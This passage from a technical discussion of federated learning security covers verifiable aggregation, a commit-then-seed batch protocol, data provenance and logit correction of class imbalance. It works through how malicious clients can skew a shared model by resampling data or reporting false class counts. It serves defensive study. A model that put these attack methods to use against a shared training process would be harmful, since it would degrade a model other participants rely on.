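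The two papers led by Duddu reach different conclusions about trusted hardware. The 2023 paper ruled it out because of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and because every participant would need suitable equipment. Side-channel attacks are a particular concern in federated learning because a malicious client owns the machine that contains the enclave. The equipment requirement is easier to meet for a consortium of hospitals, which could agree on common hardware, than for a phone service, which has to accept whatever devices its users own.

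### What end-to-end verification covers

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies only what the server does with the clients' updates. It doesn't check the clients' data, though the term "end-to-end verifiable" can suggest that it does. Clients publish commitments to their updates. The server then proves that it compared each update with the average, excluded those with low cosine similarity, and correctly averaged the rest. The proofs don't reveal which clients it excluded.

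The proofs prevent a dishonest server from changing the federation's class mix by secretly leaving out a client such as the lung clinic. Generating and checking them took minutes at the scale tested, and the filtering method lowered accuracy by less than 4% on average under attack. The proofs don't cover the clients' data, batches or training.

The server can also give a correct proof for an exclusion that does harm. One version of the rule excludes every client whose similarity is below average. If the three hospitals' class mixes stand in for their updates, Hospitals A and B have similarities of 0.88 and 0.94, and the lung clinic has 0.76. The average is 0.86, so the server excludes the lung clinic and can prove that it followed the rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues recognise that the rule can exclude up to half of the honest clients when nobody attacks, and offer an additional test for whether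 to exclude anyone.

### Random sampling from committed data

*OPFL* chooses at random which steps to audit, but the client still decides the order of its inputs. A simple protocol could take this choice away:

1. The client lists its $n$ examples with their labels and commits to the list and its length.
2. The server sends a random seed $s$.
3. A public rule turns the seed into a shuffled order $\pi_s$ for each pass through the data. With batches of size $B$, batch $j$ contains the entries $\pi_s((j-1)B+1),\dots,\pi_s(jB)$.
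4. The client trains on these batches and commits to its update.
5. The client proves that the update follows from the list, the seed and the agreed program, or the server audits random steps.

The client must commit to its list before it sees the seed. Otherwise it could arrange the list so that the shuffle puts all the hard images in the last batches. It could also pretend to lose its connection and ask for another seed whenever it disliked the order, so the server should keep the same seed and list after an interruption. *HOLMES* similarly requires an organisation that drops out to return with the same data.

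If the protocol works, every entry appears exactly once in each pass. A client can no longer sort its batches by difficulty, draw some entries more often than others, or adjust its selection as the global model changes. A FedSGD client has no batches to choose, so it only has to prove that it trained correctly.

The protocol doesn't stop a client from changing its data before it commits. The attacker in the ten-client example can commit to a list with 10 images of class 0 and 190 of class 1. Random batches of ten then contain an average of 0.1 images of class 0 and 1.9 of class 1, which is exactly the mix the attacker wanted, and all its proofs are valid.

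Even the hard-example attack still partly works, because a client can find its 64 hardest images with a surrogate model and commit to only those. It then has to either report 64 examples, which lowers its weight if the server weights clients by dataset size, or fill the list with copies. The server could require a zero-knowledge proof that all entries are different, but the client could satisfy that requirement by rotating each copy by a degree.

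None of the experiments on proofs or trusted hardware included a client that dropped, repeated or augmented correctly labelled examples, so claims about what these systems would detect in such cases are inferences from their design. The commit-then-seed protocol, which combines parts of these systems, is also only a design.

### Genuine and complete data

A proof about a committed dataset can't show that the dataset is complete, because it doesn't cover examples the client dropped before committing to it. Someone other than the client has to vouch for the original data. *Laminator* uses certificates signed by trusted organisations to establish a dataset's origin, which an enclave can't determine by computation.

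An X-ray machine could in principle sign and number every image it takes. The signatures would rule out altered images, and gaps in the numbering would reveal dropped ones. However, a hospital might have a legitimate reason to drop an image, such as blurring or a patient's refusal to consent. The machine also can't certify the diagnosis, so a hospital could still attach a false label to a genuine image. Phones are harder to check because users can delete photos at any time and no one else keeps a full record.

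If clients are allowed to commit only signed original images, the agreed training program can still augment those images, using the server's seed to choose the rotations and crops. Honest clients then keep the benefits of augmentation but can't decide which images to favour.

### Correcting the balance

The server can also correct the federation's class mix without identifying who changed it. Let $Q(y)$ be the current mix and $T(y)$ the mix the model should serve. The server has three main options.

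The server can choose or weight clients so that their average mix approaches $T$. To do this, it must estimate each client's mix, or at least which clients help with a class. Severi and colleagues use labelled examples of the class to make this estimate in their defence that more than made up for blocked updates. The server also needs time to observe the clients. With ten of 100 clients per round, they estimate that every client will have taken part at least once after about 46 rounds.

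Choosing clients can't produce a class mix outside the range of the clients' own mixes. If the lung clinic drops its tuberculosis images, Hospitals A and B still have tuberculosis shares of 5% and 10%. The federation's share was 12% before, but no weighting can then raise it above 10%.

The server can instead tell all clients to multiply the loss on class $y$ by $T(y)/Q(y)$. In the ten-client example, the weights are about 1.10 for class 0 and 0.92 for class 1. The server needs to know only the federation's overall class mix, which it can calculate under secure aggregation if clients submit their class counts. But the attacker can ignore the instruction unless it has to prove that it trained as instructed.

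Adjusting the logits doesn't depend on the clients' cooperation. After training, the server replaces each logit $z_c$ with

$$z_c-\log\frac{Q(c)}{T(c)}$$

In the ten-client example, this correction raises the class-0 logit and lowers the class-1 logit by 0.09 each, which cancels the attack's shift of −0.18. If the main holder of a rare class removes 500 of its 600 examples, the class's log-odds drop by 1.84, and the correction can undo that drop too. It can't make up for kinds of examples that appeared only in those 500 images, and it can't help at all if no client trains on the class.

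The adjustment assumes that the model follows the log-odds formula. In a large network that fits all its training data, the attack's effect may have faded by the end of training. The adjustment would then shift the log-odds by +0.18 when no correction was needed, so the server should check the result on labelled test data.

### Exploiting the correction with false counts

If the server relies on reported class counts, a client can turn the correction into an attack. Let $\hat Q$ be the mix that the server calculates from the reports. If the target mix is balanced, the remaining shift between classes 0 and 1 is

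$$\log\frac{Q(0)}{Q(1)}-\log\frac{\hat Q(0)}{\hat Q(1)}$$

The two terms cancel when the reports are truthful. But if the attacker trains on 10 images of class 0 and 190 of class 1 and reports 190 and 10, the server treats class 0 as too common and lowers its logit, which doubles the shift from −0.18 to −0.36.

False counts can do far more damage to a rare class than replacing its examples. Suppose each of ten clients has 1,000 examples, ten of them from a rare class, and the server corrects towards the true share of 1%. One client trains honestly but claims that all its examples belong to the rare class. The reported share rises to 10.9%, and the correction lowers the class's log-odds against the others by 2.5. If the client had instead replaced its ten rare examples with examples from other classes, and the server had made no correction, the log-odds would have fallen by only 0.11. The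 client doesn't have to change its data or its update to make the false claim, so defences that inspect updates can't detect this attack.

Estimating the class mix from clients' updates avoids relying on reported counts, but hard examples can distort the estimate. Severi and colleagues' defence doesn't use reported counts either, but oversampling can still skew its results, and they didn't test it against resampling. The effects of loss weights, logit adjustments and false counts described here are derived from the formulas and haven't been tested in a federation.

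Proofs could protect the correction from false counts. If clients prove their class counts and prove that they trained on randomly drawn batches, the server can calculate $Q$ and cancel the shift in log-odds without knowing who resampled or why. No one would need to prove that any dataset was complete, and the lung clinic could stay in the federation with its skewed data. The members would still have to agree on $T$.
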